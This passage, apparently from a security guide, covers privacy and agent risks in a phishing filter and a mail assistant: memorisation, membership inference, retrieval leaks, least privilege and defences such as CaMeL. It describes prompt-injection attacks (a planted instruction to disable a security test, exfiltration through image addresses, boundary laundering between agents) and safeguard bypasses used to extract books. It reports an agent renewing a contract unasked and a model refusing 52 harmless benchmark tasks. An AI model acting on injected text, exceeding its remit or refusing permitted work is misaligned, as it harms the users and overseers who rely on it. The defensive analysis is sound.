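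Image generators can memorise too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced over a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including photographs of identifiable people. Such copies were rare. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) says that in the 2023 study, researchers gave Stable Diffusion the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. By the researchers' strict test, the pictures included copies of 94 training images, about one in 3,700.

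Commercial models now have safeguards against reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. With its safeguards bypassed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0%.

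Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less, even though the books chosen were mainly ones that an open model was known to have memorised. All four models now have successors. The study shows that these safeguards can fail, but its results can't be used as a leak rate for the model a company uses today.

Sharma and Martiniani found a way to recover training images from an image generator without knowing any captions. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it, and repeated this on the result thousands of times. The picture often settled into one scene, and many of these scenes were training images, such as stock photographs and the room layouts that online shops use to display wall art. The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an old model. The attacker also needs control over the noise, which isn't possible through a service that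 accepts only written descriptions.

The mail assistant's LLM could therefore repeat a novel or a stranger's phone number. It can memorise the company's own files only if someone trains it on them. According to OWASP AI Exchange, suppliers very rarely train on customers' input, though a company should still check its contract. Fine-tuning is more of a concern, because a model has no internal access controls. If the company fine-tuned an LLM on both sales and personnel files, anyone in sales with access to the model might be able to extract personnel data.

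### Whether membership inference is a low risk for generative AI

Early experiments couldn't properly test OWASP AI Exchange's "low to zero" rating, because weak results might have meant only that the attacks were weak. Strong attacks require many reference models (the equivalent of LiRA's shadow models), and training even one LLM is expensive.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. They reported AUC, which here is the chance that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For models of various sizes trained on a single pass through an appropriate amount of text, as is usual in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was only 0.553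 for the largest model.

Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack stronger. The attack's AUC against one model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once. For another model, ten passes over the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But extracting any of the 713 was impractical, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An analyst should therefore test for membership inference and extraction separately.

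A collection of documents can still be at risk when the AUC for single documents is low. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The random choice removed a clue present in many earlier studies, which had compared old documents with new ones that a classifier can often tell apart without using the model.

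They compared their model with the official one, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. No real attacker would have such a close match. Even so, with one threshold for all document types, the main attack found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the model had seen each document once. In the example of 10,000 people, that would mean 38 correct names and 90 wrong ones. Standardising the scores and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised the share to 31.4%, so how an attacker processes the scores matters a great deal. Attacks with no reference model did little better than guessing.

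The attack began to catch most training documents once they had appeared in the training data somewhere between four and eight times. Pooling documents also helped, because the random variation between them averages out. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used in training. They needed 14 pairs when they used a reference model that an outsider could train from the published recipe, and 87 when they used an earlier published version of OLMo. Later training to make the model a helpful assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

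Fine-tuned models are more exposed because developers often train them on a small dataset several times over, and an attacker can use the original model as a reference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the losses of the fine-tuned and original models over many short stretches of text and counted how often the difference suggested membership. Across eleven datasets, the attack averaged an AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. In the example, it would name 146 people correctly and 90 wrongly. The attack needs the loss on every token, which an attacker can compute from published weights or get from some model services.

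OWASP AI Exchange's rating is reasonable for a single document that appeared once among the trillions of tokens used to train a supplier's LLM. It is too low for fine-tuned models, for text that appears many times, and for attempts to show that a developer used a whole collection. These experiments used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rates may not apply to those. The company's most likely weak point is the embedding model it fine-tuned on its own files. The studies attacked models that generate text, so the embedding model needs a separate test.

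### Extracting a model through its answers

An attacker who has copied a detection model can use the copy to practise evasion and to run membership inference without sending the company suspicious queries. The company's filter takes little work to copy because anyone who sees a score can calculate z, the constant plus the weights of the features present, as log(score / (1 − score)).

Four messages are enough to recover the whole model:

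| Message | Score | z | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0.018 | −4.0 | The constant is −4 |
| New sender only | 0.076 | −2.5 | Its weight is 1.5 |
| Payment request only | 0.057 | −2.8 | Its weight is 1.2 |
| New link domain only | 0.269 | −1.0 | Its weight is 3 |

Rounding the scores to two decimal places barely helps. The attacker would then estimate the weights as 1.45, 1.14 and 2.90, which are close enough to plan an evasion. Hiding the scores forces the attacker to work from verdicts, which takes many more queries. A neural network is harder to copy exactly, but an attacker can train a substitute on its answers. The scores in Proofpoint's email headers made this possible. To test the filter, the analyst can have a colleague try to copy it with a fixed number of queries, then measure how often the copy agrees with the filter on new mail.

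The assistant's LLM belongs to the supplier, so copying it mainly harms the supplier. Theft of the fine-tuned embedding model or the system prompt would harm the company more. A password or confidential pricing rule in the prompt is likely to leak eventually, so the analyst should read the prompt and ask for any secrets to be removed.

### Mail and prompts that leave the company

The filter reads every incoming message, so if a vendor runs it, all that mail passes through the vendor's servers. A filter on the company's own servers may still send telemetry to the vendor, which can include senders, link addresses and verdicts. Even a link address can be confidential if it contains a password-reset code.

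Some security products also send copies of suspicious messages or files, called samples, for further analysis. In the earlier test, the filter had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it sent the vendor every message it blocked, that would include about 100 of the company's 99,800 harmless emails a day. Retraining raised the false-positive rate to 0.3%, so the stronger filter would send about 300. If the vendor shares samples with other researchers, a payroll spreadsheet that resembles malware could reach them too.

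The supplier receives the assistant's whole input and has to process it unencrypted, because the model can't read encrypted data. OWASP AI Exchange points out that the same is true of hosted office software, and that a supplier may protect its servers better than the customer could.

The guide suggests several questions for a supplier:

- Where does the model run? A "private instance" may mean a private connection to a shared model.
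- What does the supplier log, and do people or programs monitor it? Some suppliers let customers opt out, but only with certain licences.
- How long does the supplier keep the data, and could a court extend that? OpenAI had to retain logs for a time because of litigation in the US.

None of these assurances apply when an employee uses an AI service the company hasn't approved, which is often called shadow AI. Suppose the clerk finds the assistant slow and pastes a supplier's contract into a free chatbot. The company has no agreement with that provider, no record of what the clerk sent and no easy way to have it deleted. Detection has a smaller version of this problem, for example when an employee uploads a suspicious attachment to a public scanning site without realising it contains customer data.

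OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving staff a good approved tool and explaining the risks of unapproved ones. Banning unapproved tools without offering an alternative leaves staff with the same reason to use them. The analyst can look for AI services in web traffic records and expense claims, and ask staff what they use, preferably with a promise that nobody will be punished for answering.

### Files that a question can bring up

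The filter retrieves little beyond records of past senders. The assistant searches the company's files, which makes existing permission problems easier to exploit.

Suppose the clerk's account can open 40,000 files, and colleagues have shared 2% of them more widely than they intended. The clerk could always open those 800 files, but had to know they existed and where to look. Now a question to the assistant can bring up any of them. The assistant looks for files that match the question, so a question about salaries will retrieve the badly shared salary file, even though the clerk may have meant to ask only about the salary budget. If the assistant instead picked five files at random for each answer, about one answer in ten would use at least one of the 800.

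In this example, the assistant follows permissions that were set incorrectly. Data can also leak when the permissions are correct but the assistant doesn't apply them. The assistant searches a database of embeddings called a vector store, which, according to OWASP AI Exchange, rarely enforces the access rules of the original documents. If the indexing software could read every file, the clerk may receive passages from files the clerk can't open.

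A tester can tell the two problems apart by putting one marked file in a folder that the test account can't open and another in a folder that is open to all staff by mistake. If the assistant quotes the first file, the index isn't enforcing permissions. If it quotes only the second, the sharing settings need correcting.

Deleted files also need a test, because deleting the original doesn't automatically delete its chunks, its embeddings or any saved answers that quote it. The tester should delete a marked file, wait until the index is due to have updated, and ask about the file again.

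The embeddings themselves are also sensitive. OWASP AI Exchange describes embedding inversion, in which an attacker who can read the vector store tries to reconstruct the original text from the stored numbers. The attacker doesn't need to query the assistant, so the attack wouldn't appear in the assistant's logs. The company should protect the vector store as carefully as the most confidential file in it.

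The assistant can reveal that a document exists even if it won't quote it. If an employee asks about redundancies in the Leeds office, the assistant might reply that the relevant plan is restricted, which confirms that there is a plan. This resembles membership inference, except that the attacker is testing the search index rather than the training data and needs no shadow models or statistics.

### Memory, logs and outputs

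The filter's record of past senders could reveal that the finance director has started emailing a law firm that specialises in takeovers, even without any email text. The assistant's memory may hold the same fact in plain words if someone mentioned it in an earlier conversation. A tester can give the assistant a made-up secret in one account, then ask for it from another account, and ask again after the first user has deleted it.

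The filter's logs contain senders, recipients and verdicts, and its quarantine holds entire messages. The assistant's logs can be worse, because if they record the full input to the LLM, they contain passages from every file the assistant retrieved, without the access rules that protected the originals. An engineer who can't open the personnel folder might read parts of it in a debugging log.

Suppose employees make 2,000 requests a day, and the assistant adds five excerpts to each. After a year, the log holds 3.65 million excerpts. If the company deletes entries after 30 days, the log holds 300,000.

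The filter's outputs leak little if outsiders can't see the scores. The assistant's outputs can contain anything in its input, even without an attacker. For example, the clerk might ask for a friendly reply to a supplier and not notice that the draft mentions a competitor's price. Testers should therefore search for their marked text in the whole output, including formatting that users don't normally see and link or image addresses like the one EchoLeak used.

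### What the protections cost

Minimisation means not collecting or including data the system doesn't need. The company could remove names and account numbers from the filter's archive, delete duplicates and keep personnel files out of the assistant's index. Removing duplicates has little downside and should reduce memorisation, given what Banaei and colleagues found about repeated documents. But a filter trained without names will find it harder to spot someone impersonating the finance director, and an assistant with no personnel files can't tell employees how much leave they have.

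Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, with lower values giving more protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Now let S be all the models for which an attacker would conclude that the record was in the training data. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate, so

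TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate can identify at most 0.27% of members. In the example of 10,000 people, it would correctly identify at most about three members and wrongly flag nine non-members. At ε = 8, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit this attack.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can influence each training step, then adding random noise. Jebreel and Sánchez consider the privacy guarantee meaningful at a privacy budget of 1 or less, but note that the method needs much more computation and inevitably makes models less useful. In their tests, measures against overfitting added less computation and reduced usefulness less, but did not guarantee privacy.

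The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, so a person with 50 emails in the archive could have an effective ε up to 50 times the stated value unless the developers treat all 50 as one record. The guarantee also protects only training data, so a differentially private LLM can still repeat a salary that the assistant has just retrieved and put in its input.

Short retention reduces what a thief can find in logs, quarantine and chat history, but it also removes evidence. If the company discovers in June that a phisher got into an account in March, it can't learn from a 30-day log which files the assistant quoted to the phisher. One compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep a record of which files each answer used. That record still needs protection, because file names can be revealing. Deleting the filter's old mail also removes examples of rare attacks.

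Self-hosting keeps prompts away from an outside model provider. OWASP AI Exchange describes it as the safest option for data that a company can't risk sending out, but a self-hosted model is usually smaller and less capable, because the largest models are typically available only from their providers. The company also has to secure and update the servers. If the model is noticeably worse, staff may go back to pasting contracts into a free chatbot. The company could host a small model for personnel and legal files and use the supplier's for everything else, but it would need another detection model to recognise the confidential files, and any that model missed would go to the supplier.

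## Limiting what each system may read and do

No test can prove that an attacker will always fail, so the analyst also has to work out how much damage each system could do if someone manipulated it. That depends on whether the system has permission to read data, change it, or send it out of the company. An attacker who wants to steal data needs a system that can read it and send it out, while one who wants a supplier's genuine invoices to disappear needs only a system that can change data.

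| Right | Phishing filter | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Every inbound message to every employee; records of past senders | One employee's mail, the files that employee can open, earlier conversations |
| Change | Moves, quarantines or deletes anyone's mail without approval | Saves drafts and notes in its memory |
| Send | Telemetry and samples to the vendor | Its whole input to the LLM supplier; possibly a request for an outside image or link |

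The filter has wider rights over mail than the assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision. The filter could delete a genuine contract, while the assistant could at most produce a misleading summary or draft, provided there is no overlooked way for data to get out.

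### Detection models that act on their own verdicts

A detection model outputs only a label or a score, but security software has to inspect content to judge it. An antivirus program opens files belonging to every user of a computer. Many products also run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they are harder for malware to disable. Mistakes there can do serious damage. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved.

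Many security products act without waiting for a person, because malware can finish encrypting files before an analyst reads the alert. They might stop a program, delete a file, lock an account or cut a laptop off from the network. An attacker who can provoke a false positive can make the product do these things to the company's legitimate programs, files, accounts or laptops.

Suppose the company blocks a sender's domain for a week after the filter catches three phishing emails from it within an hour. A phisher could send three obvious scams that appear to come from a supplier's domain, and the supplier's real invoices would stop arriving. The filter judged all three messages correctly, so a more accurate model wouldn't help. The company could count only messages that really came from the domain, shorten the block to an hour, and have someone check before blocking a regular supplier.

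The door-opening camera that OWASP AI Exchange calls "mildly" agentic has the same problem. The camera only needs to read its own picture and send one command to one lock. If the installer gave it an account that controls every lock in the building, an attacker who took over the camera could also open the server room. Limiting the account to one door wouldn't stop someone from fooling the face recognition, but it would limit what they gained. The lock could also reject the camera's command at night, regardless of what the camera detected.

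### Least privilege in NIST's draft overlay

NIST has already drafted text for some controls in its predictive-AI overlay, including least privilege. The draft tells organisations to identify and authorise the minimum access that "users, services, models, and pipelines" need for their assigned functions. The control covers people, machines and AI agents, and applies throughout the model's life. Organisations should consider giving training pipelines, inference services (which run the trained model) and monitoring agents identities that nothing else shares. They should also restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

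For the company's filter, this might mean four accounts:

| Account | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring service | Inbound mail, the current model file | Scores |
| Response service | Scores and message identifiers | Where a message is stored |
| Training pipeline | The labelled archive | Candidate models, but not the one in use |
| Monitoring agent | Scores, verdicts and error reports | Nothing |

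The scoring service is the most exposed because it opens attachments from strangers. If a malicious attachment exploited a bug in the service, the attacker could read incoming mail and falsify scores, which might still get good messages quarantined. But the attacker couldn't read years of archived mail or replace the model. If the systems all shared one account, the same bug would give access to everything in the table.

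The draft links this control to two attack identifiers, both for poisoning, so it mainly limits who can tamper with a model and does little to limit what a wrong verdict can trigger. NIST is considering a longer list of controls that includes fail-safe procedures, which would matter here because a mail server can either deliver messages unchecked or hold them all if the filter crashes. An attacker who can crash the filter gets whichever outcome the company chose, so the analyst should find out which one it is.

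### Model files that run code when loaded

For both the filter and the assistant, the account that loads the model also matters because some model files can contain code as well as parameters. Developers have long used Python's pickle format to save models. Loading a pickle file rebuilds an object by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can call other functions. A malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's commands before the model processes any input. Python's documentation warns programmers to load only pickle data they trust.

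PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a restricted loading mode that accepts only parameters and a few simple kinds of data. It became the default in version 2.6, released in 2025. In versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even in the restricted mode. Formats such as safetensors are safer because they store arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no code to execute. Some models also come with separate program files, which need the same review as any other software.

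If an engineer downloads a phishing-detection model and tries it on the live mail server, any code hidden in the file would run with the scoring service's rights, or with the engineer's, which are probably wider. The engineer should first open the file on an isolated machine with no network connection or company credentials, convert it to a data-only format, and record a cryptographic hash so that the server can reject any other version. These steps won't reveal a backdoor in the model's parameters, because backdoored parameters are also just numbers.

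### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

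Unlike the compiler, the mail assistant can't reliably tell a request from the content it reads, so a stranger can misuse its authority too by sending an email. How much the stranger gains depends on whose rights the assistant uses.

Suppose the assistant has its own account, which can read all 500,000 company files. The clerk can open only 40,000 of them, but might reach the other 460,000 by asking the assistant. OWASP AI Exchange warns that agents with their own permissions allow this privilege escalation. If the assistant acts with the clerk's rights, it can open only those 40,000. A phisher who slips it an instruction can still reach all of those, and the file server will record the clerk as the one who opened them.

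A stricter design gives the assistant its own identity and allows an action only if three sets of rights all include it:

allowed = user's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ rights needed for this task

To answer one supplier, the assistant might need only 12 of the clerk's 40,000 files. If it can read only those 12, an injected instruction could expose them but not the rest. OpenAI recommends a version of this limit in which each task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person who started the work. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and action, and the log can then record both the clerk and the assistant. However, somebody has to decide what each task needs, and a definition that is too narrow will block reasonable requests.

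The company also needs a way to revoke an agent's access. Stopping the agent may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A tester should try both during a task and check whether the agent can still open a file.

An agent can misuse its rights without being deceived. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. This is called excessive agency, which means that an agent has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires.

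### Why the model can't enforce its own limits

A developer who wants to keep the assistant out of the personnel folder should remove its account's access to that folder, because an instruction in the system prompt would work only while the LLM followed it.

OWASP AI Exchange advises developers to build access control into the software around the AI. It notes that they are tempted to leave access control to the AI itself, especially when an agent has to work with many systems. OpenAI suggests placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system should enforce the payment threshold, and the network should block unapproved destinations.

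OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that is fixing a bug when it reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may well try to comply, but the repository's rules reject the change, and the agent has permission only to propose code, not to merge it into the product. The attempt wastes some time and leaves a record. A second model could also review the agent's actions and flag odd ones, but OpenAI says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

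### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. They can't protect users who connect tools from several suppliers in this way, because the three capabilities may be spread across different products.

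The mail assistant has private data and reads untrusted mail. Employees send its drafts, but it can still communicate externally, and so has all three capabilities, unless the application blocks outside images and links. Willison counts loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, as external communication, and the EchoLeak attack got data out of Copilot through an image address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and extends it from theft to other harm. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

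- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent. Without A, it reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

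The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but Meta says it doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. For the company, that might be the most expensive result, because an assistant with only A and B can still falsely tell the clerk that the supplier confirmed its new bank account by telephone, and the clerk can then make the payment.

The phishing filter has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to private messages and can delete mail. Meta wrote the rule to address prompt injection, which doesn't affect this filter. The filter can take only a few actions, which limits it much as the rule is meant to limit an agent, although one of those actions is deletion.

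### CaMeL, step by step

The Rule of Two removes a capability from the whole session. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is designed to keep all three capabilities and control how they combine. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

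In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the DeepMind researchers with finding a gap in that split. If the quarantined model's job is to find an email address, a malicious message can make it return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from.

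Suppose the company lets a version of the assistant send files, and the clerk asks it to send a supplier the current contract at the address in the supplier's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the latest email, extract the address, find the contract, send it.
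2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It gets the email and attaches a tag, called a capability, which records the source of the text and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address in a fixed format. The address came from the email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.
4. The interpreter gets the contract, whose tag says that only staff and the supplier's registered contacts may read it.
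5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a security policy: the recipient must be someone who may read the attachment. If the address isn't registered, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the clerk.

A phisher who writes "also forward last month's mail" achieves nothing, because the program has no step for forwarding mail and the quarantined model can't add one. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, only the clerk's request and other trusted information determine which actions the program can contain. A phisher who changes the address gets past step 3 but fails at step 5.

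CaMeL doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's output is true. If the clerk asks for a summary, the model can still write that the new account is genuine, and the program will display that summary as planned.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks into which attackers insert instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a survey first posted in 2025, describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". Other researchers who have run it since found a larger drop in task performance than the survey suggests.

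*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though a few attacks succeeded against it. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have performed worse than the original.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of the two-model design from that of the policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two LLMs. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one LLM and 71% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with both. All the attacks that ran to completion failed when the policies were on, while five succeeded when they were off. So most of the security on these tasks came from planning before reading. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but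 reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

Planning first causes new failures. An ordinary agent can read an email, discover that it needs another file, and fetch it, whereas CaMeL has to anticipate that step. A request such as "do whatever this supplier needs" is nearly impossible for it to carry out, because the supplier's email determines the actions. The privileged model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so developers have to document their tools more fully.

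In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks with five LLMs. They divided each AgentDojo task among several agents, with one coordinating the others, and used no policies. Multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL in the table below, also controls what the agents pass to one another.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
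|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

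Stronger models generally lost less performance with CaMeL, probably because they write better plans, but they also had less to gain on this test. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these figures alone show a loss of performance and no security benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might well succeed. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is its guarantee, which doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

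### Where the guarantee stops, and CaMeL's successors

The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, then asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the entry as untrusted. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

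They call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every successful attack on the separately protected agents. They also prove that whenever an agent can read from an untrusted source and use the result in a request to another agent, the source can influence the second agent's plan. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

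Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the interpreter treat it as trusted. CaMeL also retries a program after an error, and whether a policy blocked the attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. An attacker who can cause enough retries could learn the whole secret.

Their alternative is an agent called Randori, written in a small programming language. They used computer-checked proofs to show that the language's tracking rules are sound. Randori develops its program on artificial data and touches the real account only once the program works. With its checks on, it completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where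 data came from can't determine whether a bill is genuine when the user has already agreed to trust it.

That exception comes from endorsement, a feature that lets Randori's program mark chosen data as trusted before it sees any data. Turning endorsement off blocked the attack, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect this way, because what they should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it expected to see. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still choose which branch the agent followed, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example,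 if a plan says to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can lead the agent to a malicious website.

All these designs give up some flexibility for security. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, quoted in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), say they designed their patterns to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A mail assistant with five well-defined jobs would lose less from this restriction than one that has to handle any request employees make.

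### Removing one right at a time

The analyst can find out which permissions the assistant needs by removing them one at a time. Suppose the company is considering a version that can send email and edit supplier records without approval. The testers make 100 attempts at each of three attacks: stealing a marked contract, changing a supplier's bank account, and putting a false statement into a summary. They also give the assistant 50 ordinary tasks. All the results in this example are invented.

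| Right removed | Contract stolen | Account changed | False summary | Ordinary tasks completed | Main function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 8 | 46 | – |
| Reading outside mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | Anything involving suppliers' messages |
| Reading company files | 0 | 5 | 8 | 27 | Answers based on contracts and invoices |
| Editing supplier records | 6 | 0 | 8 | 41 | Updating contact details |
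| Sending email | 4 | 5 | 8 | 38 | Automatic replies |
| Sending email and loading outside images or links | 0 | 5 | 8 | 36 | Automatic replies; pictures and links in answers |

When the testers remove only the assistant's right to send email, four thefts still succeed, which shows that data is escaping some other way. Blocking images and links as well stops those thefts, and the assistant fails only two more tasks. Cutting off outside mail would stop every attack but make the assistant nearly useless to the clerk.

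It would be sensible to remove the assistant's rights to edit records and to send data by any route, then rerun the test with both changes. The false summaries would remain, because to produce them the assistant needs only to read the phisher's email and answer the clerk. Permissions can't fix that, so someone has to check the text.

Results of zero successful attacks also need checking. If the file server refused the request, the attack will keep failing as long as the permission stays in place. If the LLM didn't make the request, the next 100 attempts might go differently. To find out whether the server blocks the request, the testers should look in its log for the refusal or make the forbidden request themselves from the assistant's account.

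The same method works on the filter. If the filter quarantined messages for 30 days instead of deleting them, an attacker could not destroy genuine mail by causing false positives. Phishing messages would stay on the company's servers longer, but employees would hardly notice the change.

### Approval by people

Many companies would rather keep a risky permission and have a person approve each use. Approval can stop an email that no rule anticipated, but only if the person is paying attention. Willison describes how people start saying yes to everything when software asks them too often, and mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta likewise says that a design that follows Meta's own rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

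Web browsers provide better evidence than these arguments and the anecdote. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million real security warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's encryption, they continued past 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People didn't ignore every warning, and their behaviour varied greatly with the kind of warning and the browser. Approving an assistant's email is a different task, since most requests will be legitimate and refusing one means more work.

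Suppose the assistant prepares 600 emails a day for approval. At 20 seconds each, employees would spend three hours and 20 minutes reviewing them, and most would soon spend less than 20 seconds on each. If software sent replies without approval when they go to a registered supplier address and contain no attachment or payment details, perhaps 45 emails would still need review. Employees could spend a minute on each and finish in 45 minutes. The rule should use the supplier register rather than the record of past senders, because a phisher can get into that record by sending a friendly note first.

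OpenAI advises that the approval screen show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Ordinary software should fill in those details, because a manipulated LLM could describe its own email as a routine reply. A reviewer can stop a message from going out, but by then the assistant has already read the files, and their contents may leak by another route.

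The company can measure approval fatigue by occasionally adding a harmless test email with an obvious fault, such as a contract addressed to the wrong supplier. If employees stop 18 of 20 test emails in the first week but only 11 of 20 two months later, approval has become a much weaker control than it was designed to be. The company should then reduce the number of approval requests or take away the system's permission to send email.

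## Checking a detection model's verdicts

The filter labels each message either phishing or harmless, and the company often learns later whether the label was right, for example when a supplier phones about an unpaid invoice or a linked website turns out to collect passwords. The company can therefore count the filter's mistakes.

### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose the company lowers the filter's blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, then establishes the truth about every message that arrives in one day:

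| | Flagged | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
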